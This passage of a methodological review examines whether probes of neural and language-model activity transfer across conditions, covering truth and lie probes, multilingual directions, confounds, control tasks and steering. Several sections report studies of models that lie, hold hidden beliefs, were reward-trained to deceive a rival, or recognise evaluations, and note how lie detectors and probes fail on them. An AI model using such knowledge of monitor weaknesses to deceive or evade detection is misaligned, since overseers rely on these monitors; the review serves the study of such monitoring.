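A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude from this, and from experiments in which they erased directions, that general truth directions exist alongside more specific ones. On this view, a probe trained on a single dataset picks up a mixture of both and may miss the general part.

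The joint probe's success is weak evidence for a shared representation, because its training data included every test condition. One probe can work on many datasets even if their truth directions are unrelated. Suppose seven datasets have equally long and mutually perpendicular coding vectors, and the distance between the classes is six times the standard deviation of the noise. A probe trained on one dataset then has an AUROC of 0.50 on the others. But a probe along the sum of the seven vectors has an AUROC of 0.95 on every dataset, because the sum has a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with each vector.

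Azizian and colleagues observed something close to this. The sum of their seven separately trained probes performed about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets, and both were only slightly worse than dedicated probes. They took this as evidence that the directions were nearly orthogonal, while Ying and colleagues took the success of a joint probe as evidence for a general direction. The success of joint training alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

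The joint probe had to label true statements as lies when they followed the dishonest instruction, but as honest in ordinary contexts. The correct label is the exclusive-or of truth and instruction. A linear probe can solve this problem if the model encodes the combination of the two, as in the distorted square, even if the model has no general representation of honesty.

### How far the results fit together

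| Study | Target | Training data | Layer | Where transfer was poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Truth of a statement | Mostly affirmative statements | 52 to last | Negations |
| Bürger and colleagues | Truth of a statement | Affirmative and negated statements | 12 | None of the main statement types |
| Poulis and colleagues | Truth of a statement | One task at a time | All | Negations in early layers, counting |
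| Azizian and colleagues | Correctness of the model's answer | One or more question sets | 21 and 28 | Most other question sets |
| Ying and colleagues | Truth of a statement, lying | One kind of truth or lie | 33 | Sycophantic lies |

Much of the dispute about negation comes from probing different layers. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are opposite in early layers, perpendicular in middle layers and aligned in later ones. Poulis and colleagues found the same pattern. But Levinstein and Herrmann found below-chance accuracy in late layers, where the directions should have aligned. This may be because their model was older than Llama 3.1, or because their non-linear probes fitted associations between words more closely. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

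A probe can learn to ignore a feature only if that feature varies independently of truth in the training data. Including negated statements breaks the link between truth and association, and linear probes then transfer to negations on new topics. It is less clear how much variety probes need to transfer across other changes. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer, but in Azizian and colleagues' study, training on six datasets was not enough for transfer to a seventh.

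The importance of the target is clearest in arithmetic. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements, a probe trained on single-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts. When Qwen 2.5 answered questions itself, probes for correct answers transferred poorly between arithmetic and general knowledge. The studies also differed in model, layer and the difficulty of the arithmetic, so the target may not be the only cause. Testing both targets in one model, with the same facts and sums, would show how much the target matters.

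None of these differences fully explains the failure on counting, where Poulis and colleagues kept the target and layer the same and the probe still missed information that was present. They also do not guarantee that a probe will work on lies unlike those in its training data. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes. On lies that models told because of their prompts, all four detectors performed better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

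Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify what the models believed.

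## Do concept directions transfer across languages?

Translation changes nearly every word of a sentence but keeps its meaning, so languages are natural conditions for a transfer test. Researchers have tested two kinds of direction. A concept direction runs from one value of a concept to the other within a single language, for example from ungrammatical to grammatical English sentences. If the direction is the same in Spanish, a grammaticality decoder trained on English should also work on Spanish. A language direction runs from a word to its translation, for example from "water" to "agua". Tests of a language direction use words as the conditions. If the direction is the same for every word, a decoder that learns to tell English from Spanish on some words should also work on others.

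A language direction that is consistent across concept values is weak evidence that concept directions transfer across languages. In the expansion for four centroids, let a be the part of the activity that changes with language, b the part that changes with the concept, and d the part that changes with their combination. The concept direction is 2(b + d) in one language and 2(b − d) in the other, while the language direction is 2(a + d) for one value of the concept and 2(a − d) for the other. Unless d is zero, one kind of direction can be consistent while the other is not. For example, if the three vectors are perpendicular, a has length 3, and b and d have length 1, the two language directions have a cosine of 0.8, but the two concept directions have a cosine of 0.

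### One language direction for many words

Yang and colleagues tested language directions in Gemma 4 E2B using 18 language pairs, such as English–Spanish and French–German, with 80 common words and their translations for each pair. The model read each word on its own, and the researchers recorded the activity after the last layer. The coding vectors of different words had a mean cosine of 0.207. The researchers had proved that certain activation functions weaken parallelism, so they then made the activation function in the last block linear. The mean cosine rose for all 18 pairs, to 0.242 on average.

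Their decoder was tested on held-out words rather than held-out languages. For each language pair, they trained a probe on 40 word pairs to tell the two languages apart, then tested it on the 80 words in the other 40 pairs. Average accuracy was 0.944 before the change and 0.953 after it. Accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 language pairs and fell only for French–Spanish, from 0.850 to 0.838. With 80 test words, that fall means one more word was misclassified, and the average gain is less than one word. They also used a single split into training and test words, and 15 of the 18 language pairs include English, so the 17 results are not independent.

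An accuracy of 0.944 is compatible with a mean cosine of only 0.207 because the probe was trained on 40 word pairs at once. Suppose each coding vector has a part shared by all words and a perpendicular part specific to one word. If the vectors are equally long, a mean cosine of 0.207 means that the shared part accounts for 20.7% of the squared length. Averaging 40 vectors keeps the shared part but reduces the squared length of the word-specific part to a fortieth. The average then has a cosine of 0.43 with the coding vector of a new word, about twice the cosine between two single words.

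Spelling may also help the probe. Six of the languages do not use the Latin alphabet, so a probe that separates English from Korean, for example, may be detecting the script. But the English–Spanish list pairs "metal" with "metal", which no decoder can tell apart when the words appear alone.

### Difficulty and hidden instructions

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested a concept direction for difficulty. They translated about 4,000 competition mathematics problems from English into 20 other languages and trained linear probes to predict how difficult each problem was for people. They split the problems before training so that no test problem appeared in the training data in any language. Otherwise, a probe could have done well on a French problem because it had been trained on the English version.

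The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, using the best layer for each combination of training and test language.

| Model | Same language | New language | Average best layer, same language | Average best layer, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.822 | 0.783 | 30 | 16 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.805 | 0.771 | 23 | 9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.797 | 0.761 | 12 | 6 |
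| Qwen3-8B | 0.849 | 0.783 | 14 | 9 |

Probes transferred best at earlier layers than the ones where they worked best within a language. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, testing transfer at the best same-language layer instead of the best transfer layer lowered the correlation by 0.177, while using the best transfer layer within a language lowered it by only 0.014. Like AUROC, a rank correlation is unaffected by a constant offset, so the direction itself must differ between languages in the late layers. Mathematics probably favours transfer because numbers and formulas look much the same in every language.

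Transfer sometimes peaks in later layers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an AI agent has read material containing hidden malicious instructions. The researchers translated a benchmark for such agents into Chinese and trained probes on Qwen3-8B in each language. At layer 25 of 36, the English probe had an AUROC of 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese, and the Chinese probe had 0.976 on Chinese and 0.953 on English. Transfer in both directions was strongest in layers 23 to 26, whereas difficulty probes for the same model transferred best at around layer 9, so the best layer evidently depends on the concept. The Chinese version kept the original structure of tasks, tools and injected instructions, which may have made transfer easier.

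### Grammaticality

Grammaticality is a harder concept to transfer, because a sentence can break rules in one language that do not exist in another. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested five models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. The researchers first checked that probes trained within each language could detect grammaticality there. Successful probes averaged only 61.4% accuracy in these languages and 66.6% in English. With English-trained probes, the share that succeeded fell only slightly in two Llama models but sharply in OLMo-7B-hf and Qwen3-4B.

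These probes used a fixed threshold rather than AUROC, so the sharp falls might come from an offset between languages instead of a change in the concept's direction.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did report AUROC in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They trained a probe on 50,000 English sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested it on acceptability benchmarks in six other languages, so both the language and the kinds of error were new. The last column of the table gives the range for probes trained on one of the other five languages.

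| Test language | English-trained, Gemma-2-9B | English-trained, Llama-3.2-1B | Trained on another language, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49–0.59 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49–0.56 |

For comparison, the English-trained probe for Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.79 on BLiMP, a large English benchmark. The probe measured more than how likely each sentence was. On Russian, for example, its AUROC was 0.65, while the probability the same model assigned to each sentence had an AUROC of 0.47.

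Probes trained on other languages did worse, which Wang and colleagues suggest is because English dominates the model's training data and its internal representations. Their results do not establish this, because they do not report how well each of these probes worked in its own language. A probe with a low score may have had little to transfer. The training data also differed, since the English probe was trained on artificially damaged sentences and the others on the acceptability benchmarks. Training every probe on damaged sentences in its own language would make the comparison fairer.

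Evidence that models work internally in English also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several ways of identifying the language of a model's intermediate activity. Converting the activity directly into words suggested much more English than comparing the same activity with typical activity for each language.

### Probes that fail in their own language

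Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows how much a weak probe can complicate a study of transfer. The study used XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, and 17 languages whose verbs agree with their subjects. For each language, Rahbar trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement using the model's middle-layer activity at the verb, then tested it on the other 16 languages, for a total of 272 transfers.

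Transfer accuracy fell as the grammatical distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. This is what one would expect if similar languages have similar grammaticality directions. But four of the probes did not work even in their own language, where chance is 0.5:

- Hindi: 0.375
- Urdu: 0.433
- Turkish: 0.493
- Arabic: 0.497

The average over all 17 languages was 0.729. Four of the probes had not found a usable direction, so their failures on other languages are not evidence of whether the languages share a direction. These four probes account for 64 of the 272 transfers.

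The four languages are also among the five most distant from the rest of the sample. Across all 17 languages, probes tended to be less accurate in their own language when that language was farther, on average, from the others (r = −0.74). Some of the apparent effect of distance could therefore come from poor probes. When Rahbar dropped the four languages, leaving 156 transfers, the correlation between distance and transfer weakened to −0.47, and the share of variance explained by distance fell from 43% to 22%.

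Bad probes did not necessarily cause half of the original effect, because removing the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even when every probe works. Rahbar found only three other sets of four languages whose removal would narrow the range as much, and removing them left correlations of −0.46, −0.33 and −0.48. These sets are a poor control because each contains three of the four failing languages, plus Basque. Separating the two explanations would require distant languages with good probes.

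It is unclear why the four probes failed. Differences in the amount of training data do not explain it, since nearly all the probes had 180 training pairs and the Basque probe reached 0.755 with only 163. Another layer or word position might have worked better. The Hindi score is significantly below chance, which Rahbar thinks may be due to reversed labels or a wrongly located verb. Leaving Hindi out hardly changes the overall correlations.

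### Why 272 transfers are not 272 observations

Each language appears in 32 of the 272 transfers, 16 times as the training language and 16 times as the test language. If the Turkish probe is poor, all 16 transfers from Turkish will be worse. Each distance is also used twice, since the distance from English to Turkish is the same as from Turkish to English. A significance test that treats the transfers as independent therefore counts the same peculiarity of Turkish many times.

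The languages are therefore the independent units. To test the correlation, Rahbar shuffled the language names in the table of distances, so that all the distances for one language moved together, and recalculated the correlation each time. None of 10,000 shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the observed −0.66. The correlation of −0.47 among the 13 remaining languages was also significant (p = 0.025), but resampling the languages gave a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.18, so its size is very uncertain.

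The unit of analysis changed the conclusion of a second experiment. Rahbar steered the model by adding one language's grammaticality direction to its activity while it processed another language. On average, this increased the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than random directions of the same size did. The benefit seemed to decline with the distance between the languages (r = −0.22). This decline was significant when the 272 language pairs were treated as independent (p = 0.0006), but not when the test shuffled the languages (p = 0.155). The experiment provides evidence that steering works across languages, but not that it works better between similar ones.

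Even 17 may overstate the number of independent cases, because Hindi and Urdu are closely related and the sample includes five Romance languages. The results also come from one model, one grammatical rule and one layer. Adding more language pairs would not remove these limits.

### Moving activity from one language to another

*Activation patching* means replacing part of a model's activity with activity from another prompt to see how the output changes. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) applies this method to 26 checkpoints saved during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B. In one example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace the model's activity at that word, from a chosen layer onwards, with the average activity from prompts that translate "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian.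 If the model then produces "moulin", the French word for "mill", it can use a meaning that came from other languages.

For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted word at least as accurately as when it translated that word normally, and this was already true early in training. Some of the improvement came from a change in word sense rather than better translation. The French word "avocat", for instance, can mean "avocado" or "attorney". The model normally chose "avocado", but after patching it chose "attorney", the correct answer in the dataset. Averaging over languages that have separate words for the two meanings had removed the ambiguity.

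Unlike transferring a decoder, patching provides causal evidence, because the model has to use the inserted activity. But it is less informative about coding directions. Patching moves the whole activity vector, and the model's later layers can process it non-linearly, so success does not require a shared linear direction. Averaging over dozens of language pairs also preserves what the languages have in common and shrinks what is specific to each. Patching could therefore succeed even if a probe trained on one language failed on another. The experiment also covered only single nouns, and most of the results come from one small model.

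### Languages that converge during training and across layers

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained probes to identify the language of a text from the activity of BLOOM-560M. After 1,000 training steps, the probes did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. They also measured how well individual neurons predicted 200 concepts, such as "house", in each language. As training continued, the same neurons increasingly predicted the same concepts in different languages.

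Riemenschneider and Frank conclude that the model starts with separate representations for each language and gradually merges them. Körner and colleagues found little sign of such a language-specific stage in EuroLLM. The two studies used different models and methods. EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints also span four trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training, about 150 billion tokens apart on average, so a brief language-specific stage could have ended before the first checkpoint.

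A trained model's representations of different languages can also converge from layer to layer. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave LLaMA3-8B the same questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. When they plotted the model's activity in two dimensions, the languages formed separate groups in the first layers, moved together in the middle and separated again near the end. Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the others. In the middle layers, questions with similar meanings also tended to have the same nearest neighbours in different languages.

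Neither finding directly tests whether a concept decoder transfers. The distance between two language groups depends on a, the part of the activity that changes with language, while the agreement of concept directions depends on d relative to b. Languages can therefore be far apart and still have parallel concept directions. Nearest neighbours, like similarities between concepts, can stay the same under a rotation that makes a decoder fail, so they can't replace a transfer test either. However, convergence reduces the offset that can make a fixed threshold inaccurate.

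## What may be concluded when a decoder transfers or fails to?

If a decoder transfers, its direction in activity space separates the classes in both sets of conditions. That direction may not encode the variable the researcher meant to test, because any feature that correlates with the label in both sets could also produce transfer. If the decoder fails to transfer, the failure rules out only the direction it used, and another direction might still separate the classes in both sets.

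### When wording goes with the label

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on statements about animals and tests it on statements about cities. In both topics, the true statements begin with "It is known that" and the false ones with "Some people say that". The probe transfers almost perfectly, but it may be detecting little more than the opening phrase.

To put numbers on this, let one axis of the activity encode truth (x is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones) and another the opening phrase (y is 3 for "It is known that" and −3 for "Some people say that"). The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. A probe along the difference between the class means computes x + 3y and classifies positive scores as true. Crossing the phrase with the label adds the two middle rows of this table:

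| Statement | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| It is known that Paris is in France | 10 | 99.9% |
| Some people say that Paris is in France | −8 | 0.6% |
| It is known that Paris is in Spain | 8 | 0.6% |
| Some people say that Paris is in Spain | −10 | 99.9% |

If all four kinds of statement are equally common, the probe is 50% accurate. A new probe trained on all four is 84% accurate on each kind. It does not use the opening phrase, because the phrase no longer predicts the label. Removing a confound can therefore lower the reported accuracy while making the probe better. The old probe had also learned something about truth, since it ranks true statements above false ones with the same opening phrase at an AUROC of 0.67.

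A similar confound affected research on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Earlier probes had transferred to new datasets, but the test prompts in those datasets usually shared a rigid format, such as multiple choice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied prompt format and purpose independently, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

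| Prompts | Probe trained on rigid tests and free-form requests | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, rigid format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, rigid format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. It is less clear what the other probe learned, because its training data included all four kinds of prompt. The free-form tests came from a dataset of dialogues, and a language model had rewritten the user requests into the rigid format. The probe could therefore have relied on traces of these sources. Testing it on a source left out of training would show whether it relied on them.

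Some confounds are harder to spot. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested earlier truth and lie probes on data where truth was at odds with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, a model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, eight of the nine probes had an AUROC below 0.4, and five were near or below 0.1. The ninth scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another, in which the model played a character who held a false belief.

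The researchers then trained their own probe, adding questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 1.000 on all three of their confound tests, as expected from its training. A more informative test used answers from models playing characters such as flat-earthers and astrologers. When true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.976, while the earlier probes ranged from 0.325 to 0.901.

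Crossing removes only the confounds a researcher has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the role-play answers, so some other feature must have affected its scores.

Transfer also doesn't mean that the code is invariant, even without a confound. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* reports false positives from cross-classification of brain scans of the primary visual cortex. The study trained decoders to read the position of a striped pattern at one orientation and tested them at others. Neurons in this area typically respond to a particular orientation at a particular position. But each measurement point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so it can respond to a position at every orientation even if no single neuron does.

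### Control tasks, untrained networks and raw inputs

A probe with many parameters can succeed by memorizing. To label words as nouns, verbs and so on, it can store a label for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this ability by training the same kind of probe on random labels, where each word in the vocabulary keeps the same label wherever it occurs. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

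On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy on the real labels may therefore reflect its own capacity rather than additional information in ELMo's activity.

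A control task can't detect a confound. The probe that detects the phrase "It is known that" would be highly selective, because it applies one simple rule without memorizing. Testing on held-out conditions also prevents memorization from helping if the test items are new. Control tasks therefore matter most when the same words or problems appear in both training and test conditions.

The random labels must also preserve any structure the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by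 an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Selectivity depends on the activity as well as the probe. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompting-based probe was 74.48% accurate on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real labels. This made it the least selective probe tested by this measure, although another comparison in the paper suggested the opposite.

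Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show whether training produced the structure. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe of this layer was 96.3% accurate, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on training those layers. But selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained layer, so similar accuracy doesn't mean similar encoding. Better transfer in the trained network doesn't rule out a confound either, because training can also give a network a clear direction for a confounding feature, such as an opening phrase.

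Another comparison is to train the same decoder on the raw input, such as pixels or word counts. In the Paris example, a decoder that uses only word counts would transfer perfectly, exposing the confound even if nobody had suspected it. Rahbar cites a brain-imaging case in which the scanner that produced an image could be identified before a model had any pretraining. If the raw-input decoder fails, this rules out only confounds that are easy to read from the input. Word counts do not determine whether an answer follows an instruction, for example.

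### New to the decoder or new to the network

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out conditions were new to the decoder but not to the monkeys. The same is true of the digit network, which learned from labelled images of all eight digits. A parity decoder trained on six digits therefore generalizes to two whose parity the network had already learned. A network that had never seen a 7 could not work out from its shape that it is odd. High cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for parity is therefore evidence about how training arranges familiar digits, not about what the network would do with a new one.

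Testing genuine novelty requires withholding conditions from the network or animal itself:

1. Train it on every combination of context and value except one, such as context 2 with a reward.
2. Train decoders on activity from the familiar combinations, then leave them unchanged.
3. Present the missing combination, and record the activity and the response before giving any feedback.
4. Repeat with other combinations withheld, using new networks or animals, and check whether the geometry of the familiar conditions predicts which responses are correct.

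If the code is factorized, the position of the missing centroid follows from the other three. It should be at

centroid(context 2, reward) = centroid(context 1, reward) + centroid(context 2, no reward) − centroid(context 1, no reward)

In the expansion for four centroids, the actual position differs from this prediction by four times the combination component d. In the distorted square, d is a third as long as the context component a, so the error is longer than a, but a context decoder would still classify the new condition correctly. Successful decoding is therefore a much weaker result than an accurate prediction of the new activity.

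Bernardi and colleagues' proposed experiment, in which a monkey learns a new cue with three of a context's four conditions, also assumes that learning the cue leaves the existing geometry largely intact. Ito and colleagues' networks did face something new, because they had to perform 64 combinations of rules without training on the full tasks. Novelty is harder to guarantee for pretrained language models, whose training data may contain almost any familiar fact or task. The made-up words in Zeng and Wang's experiment ensure that particular items are new, but the kind of task may still be familiar.

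### A shared direction can go unnoticed

A probe may fail to transfer because it worked poorly even in its own condition, as with four of Rahbar's languages, or because its threshold was wrong for the new condition. But a good probe with a suitable threshold can also miss a direction that both domains share. Ying and colleagues argue that a probe trained on one domain may combine general and domain-specific directions.

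Suppose the coding vector of truth in each domain is g + s, where g is the same in every domain and s is specific to one. The specific vectors are perpendicular to g and to one another. If g has length 2, each s has length 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a probe trained on one domain has an AUROC of 1.00 there but only 0.67 on another. A probe along g alone would reach 0.92 on every domain. Averaging the coding vectors of more domains brings a probe closer to g:

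| Number of training domains | AUROC on a new domain | AUROC on a new domain if g is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

After training on six domains, the probe still does much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that domain would. Azizian and colleagues' poor results after training on six datasets are therefore compatible with a shared direction. Checking whether performance on new domains rises with the number of training domains is more informative than any single failure.

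Transfer far below chance is even weaker evidence that information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the labels can't show which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the required answer will rank the true bits in reverse.

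Reward training taught a Gemma-2-9B model to lie on every rival trial in the test. In its last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activity. The bit was therefore still available, and the first probes' failure is not evidence that the model had erased or hidden it. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, and might have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. Their success does not show that the model used or believed the bit.

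Retraining a probe for every condition can also create a false impression of change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions and trained a new ally probe for each. The AUROCs of these probes on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with a separate reference instruction and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For the instruction with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials.

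### Erasing directions to see what remains

Ying and colleagues separated general from specific truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the activity and training another on what was left. Probes trained on all domains together gave five orthogonal general directions. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After they also removed nine directions shared by smaller groups of domains, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate on that domain but performed near chance on the others.

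The near-chance transfer results largely from the method, which removes shared directions until little shared information is left. The more informative finding is that truth could still be decoded within each domain. But a domain-specific direction may reflect a quirk of one dataset rather than a separate kind of truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and the paper acknowledges that this may have introduced spurious features.

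In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method for removing the information that linear probes use to read a variable. They erased the truth information for one kind of statement, such as logical ones, and trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe had perfect accuracy on the kind it was trained on, performed at chance on the erased kind, and transferred to some of the remaining kinds but not all. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased kind and the training kind. Some truth directions thus appear to be shared by several domains but not all.

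A probe trained on every domain can work by adding up unrelated directions, so its success is weak evidence of a single concept. To compare the directions for different tasks, Azizian and colleagues trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of the units the probes kept, while the pairs with successful transfer shared more than 30%. But low overlap is weak evidence of separate concepts, because when several units carry the same signal, the probes for two tasks may keep different ones.

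Ying and colleagues' five general directions are evidence against the simplest case, in which joint training only adds up unrelated directions. Suppose each domain has one coding vector, these vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the noise is the same in every direction. Deleting the direction of their sum leaves remainders that add up to zero, so any direction that still works on some domains must be reversed on others. Finding four more general directions therefore suggests additional shared structure, but it could also mean that each deletion removed only part of the difference between true and false statements, since Ying and colleagues note that the method is not ideal for complete erasure. A better test would leave one domain out of the whole procedure and then try the general directions on it.

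### Does the network use the direction?

Information can be readable without affecting what a network does. Ying and colleagues tested this by adding truth directions to the activity of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

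On average, domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. In the tenth of questions where the model most strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. When it initially favoured the wrong answer, steering had almost no effect. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely without making the correct one more likely.

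Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for control. They also note that the test favoured the specific directions, because many of these came from factual datasets similar to the test questions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so whether a direction matched the questions may have mattered more than how general it was. Repeating the experiment with questions about ethics or fiction would help separate these explanations.

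A probe's weights can also be the wrong vector for steering. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the best decoder subtracts 0.8 times the second neuron's rate, although only the first neuron's average rate differs between the classes. Adding the decoder's weights to the activity would needlessly change the second neuron's rate. The coding vector between the class means is a more natural choice. If adding that vector also fails to change the output, the network may still use the information at another layer or in a non-linear way.

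If steering works, its effect still needs to be compared with that of random vectors of the same size, as in Rahbar's experiment, because any disturbance can change the output slightly. Training a network to make its directions more parallel, as Zeng and Wang did, is a stronger intervention on the geometry, but the training can also give the network information about the correct answers.

### Controls for a convincing study

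The controls a study needs depend on its claim. For instance, a study needs steering experiments to claim that the network relies on the monitored direction, but not to show that the monitor works on new data.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Train and test a separate decoder within each condition | Mistaking a weak signal or a bad probe for a changed direction |
| Cross suspected confounds with the label | Mistaking wording, format or obedience for the variable |
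| Run the same transfer test on raw inputs and an untrained network | Crediting training with structure that was already there |
| Use a control task that matches the structure a probe could exploit | Mistaking memorization for encoding |
| Compare CCGP with randomly placed centroids | Mistaking lucky transfer between a few conditions for abstraction |
| Report both accuracy and AUROC for each condition | Mistaking a shifted threshold for a changed direction |
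| Apply one unchanged decoder to all the conditions being compared | Mistaking differences between probes for differences in the activity |
| Add training domains while keeping a whole domain for testing | Mistaking a sum of specific directions for a general one, or one failed transfer for proof that none exists |
| Withhold some conditions from the network or animal | Mistaking the arrangement of familiar conditions for the ability to handle new ones |
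| Steer with the direction and with random ones of equal size | Mistaking readable information for information the network uses |
| Treat languages, subjects or models as the independent units | Mistaking many comparisons of the same few cases for many observations |
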